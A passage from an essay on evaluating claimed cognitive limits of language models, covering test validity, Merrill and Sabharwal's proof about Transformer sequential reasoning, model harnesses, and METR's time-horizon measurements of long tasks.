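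A model that lacks an ability should also fail other tests of it. This is hard to check because tests that correlate in people may not do so in models. Hou and colleagues grouped their 13 tests in the usual way, under headings such as working memory and cognitive control. They tried to predict how models from a new family would do on one test from their scores on the others. Knowing which tests belonged to the same group reduced the error by only about 3%, and about one in seven random groupings did at least as well. The two working memory tests that both people and models took had a correlation of 0.32 in people and 0.08 in models. The researchers caution that this does not make the groups meaningless. But a low n-back score is evidently a poor guide to how a model will do on another memory test, so calling it a "working memory deficit" suggests a generality that nobody has shown.

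The strongest support would be a proof. Millière and Rathkopf cite 2024 work by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, who proved that Transformers cannot solve many sequential reasoning problems in a single pass, the calculation that produces one token. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of sequential steps in each pass, however long the problem is. One such problem is following a ball through a long series of swaps between cups. A proof can establish this limit even for Transformers that do not exist yet, which no experiment could do.

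However, a proof holds only under its conditions. If the model may write down where the ball is after each swap, it gets a new pass for every step, and Merrill and Sabharwal showed that this extends what Transformers can compute. The proof also concerns problems of growing length, so it does not establish whether a particular model can follow twelve swaps without writing down the steps. Patel's argument that attention can only weaken a printed word is not a proof of this kind.

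How much evidence a claim needs also depends on how general it is. To say that GPT-4o had a limit in 2025, a researcher needs careful tests of GPT-4o, with its settings and tools stated. A claim about current models requires a varied sample that includes the best ones. Hou and colleagues, for example, write that the gaps they found describe their panel of models, "not fixed properties of language models". A claim about the Transformer design requires a proof or, failing that, consistent failures in Transformers trained in very different ways. One success would refute such a claim. Xiong and colleagues trained a small Transformer to do working memory tasks perfectly, which shows that the design allows such tasks, though not that any chatbot has learned them.

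### Unhuman methods and outside help

Some researchers would deny that a model has an ability if it passes the test by a method no person would use. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism. They argue that a model that has learned a procedure for adding any two numbers can add, even if people do it differently. They accept that researchers have to start from human abilities, since these are the ones researchers know best, but they treat those abilities as a guide to what to look for, not as a requirement.

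This seems right, as long as the method is general. Gemini 2.5 Pro's grid-puzzle rule about shape size and colour number was a problem because it would fail on most new grids of the same type. A strange rule that kept working would not have this problem. To find out which kind of rule a model has, researchers need items on which the human method and the suspected alternative give different answers, such as the altered alphabets and the faux pas stories with new endings.

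Tools raise a similar issue because they can do part of a task for the model. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents that carry out long tasks, points out that the software around a model, its *harness*, can let it complete a task much longer than its context window by repeatedly summarising what has happened so far. To find out how much each contributes, a tester can keep the harness and swap in a weaker model, then keep the original model and strip down the harness. If the weaker model does just as well, most of the success came from the harness.

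### Control and long tasks

If a model cannot keep naming ink colours through forty words of a Stroop test, it might also lose sight of its goal during a job that takes hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has measured how models do on long jobs. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. In early 2025, the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed the horizon doubling every four months, and the November 2026 update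 found that some abilities are still growing exponentially. If the horizon has kept doubling every four months, it is now about a day.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. The time horizons were less certain, because people differ a lot in how long they take, and a systematic error as large as those differences would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A one-day horizon could then be as short as about ten hours, but even ten hours is far too long for a system that cannot keep to a goal, so the strong form of the worry is probably wrong.

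Poor executive control could still be limiting the models to a lesser degree. METR's tasks are mostly in software, where an agent can often run its program, see that something is wrong and correct it. The tasks are also self-contained. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer with little background could finish in two hours, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. Models do less well at tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But a person with excellent self-control can still have poor judgement, so these failures are little evidence about executive control.

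Other research on long tasks does not isolate control either. In *LUMINA* (2026), two Qwen3 models succeeded much less often in simulated environments as tasks required more steps, but this would happen to any agent that has to be almost perfect at every step. Removing part of the record of earlier steps helped smaller models and could hurt larger ones, perhaps because the record distracts smaller models but is useful to larger ones. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on simple tasks like their running totals is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, which can go wrong in many more ways.

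A two-by-two design would be a more direct test. Researchers could write short and long programming tasks, and include in half of each an instruction that goes against a strong habit, such as a rule to name variables in an unusual way. If the rule lowered a model's score by 5 points on ten-minute tasks and 30 points on ten-hour tasks, and the model could still state the rule correctly at the end, weak control would be a good explanation for the difference.
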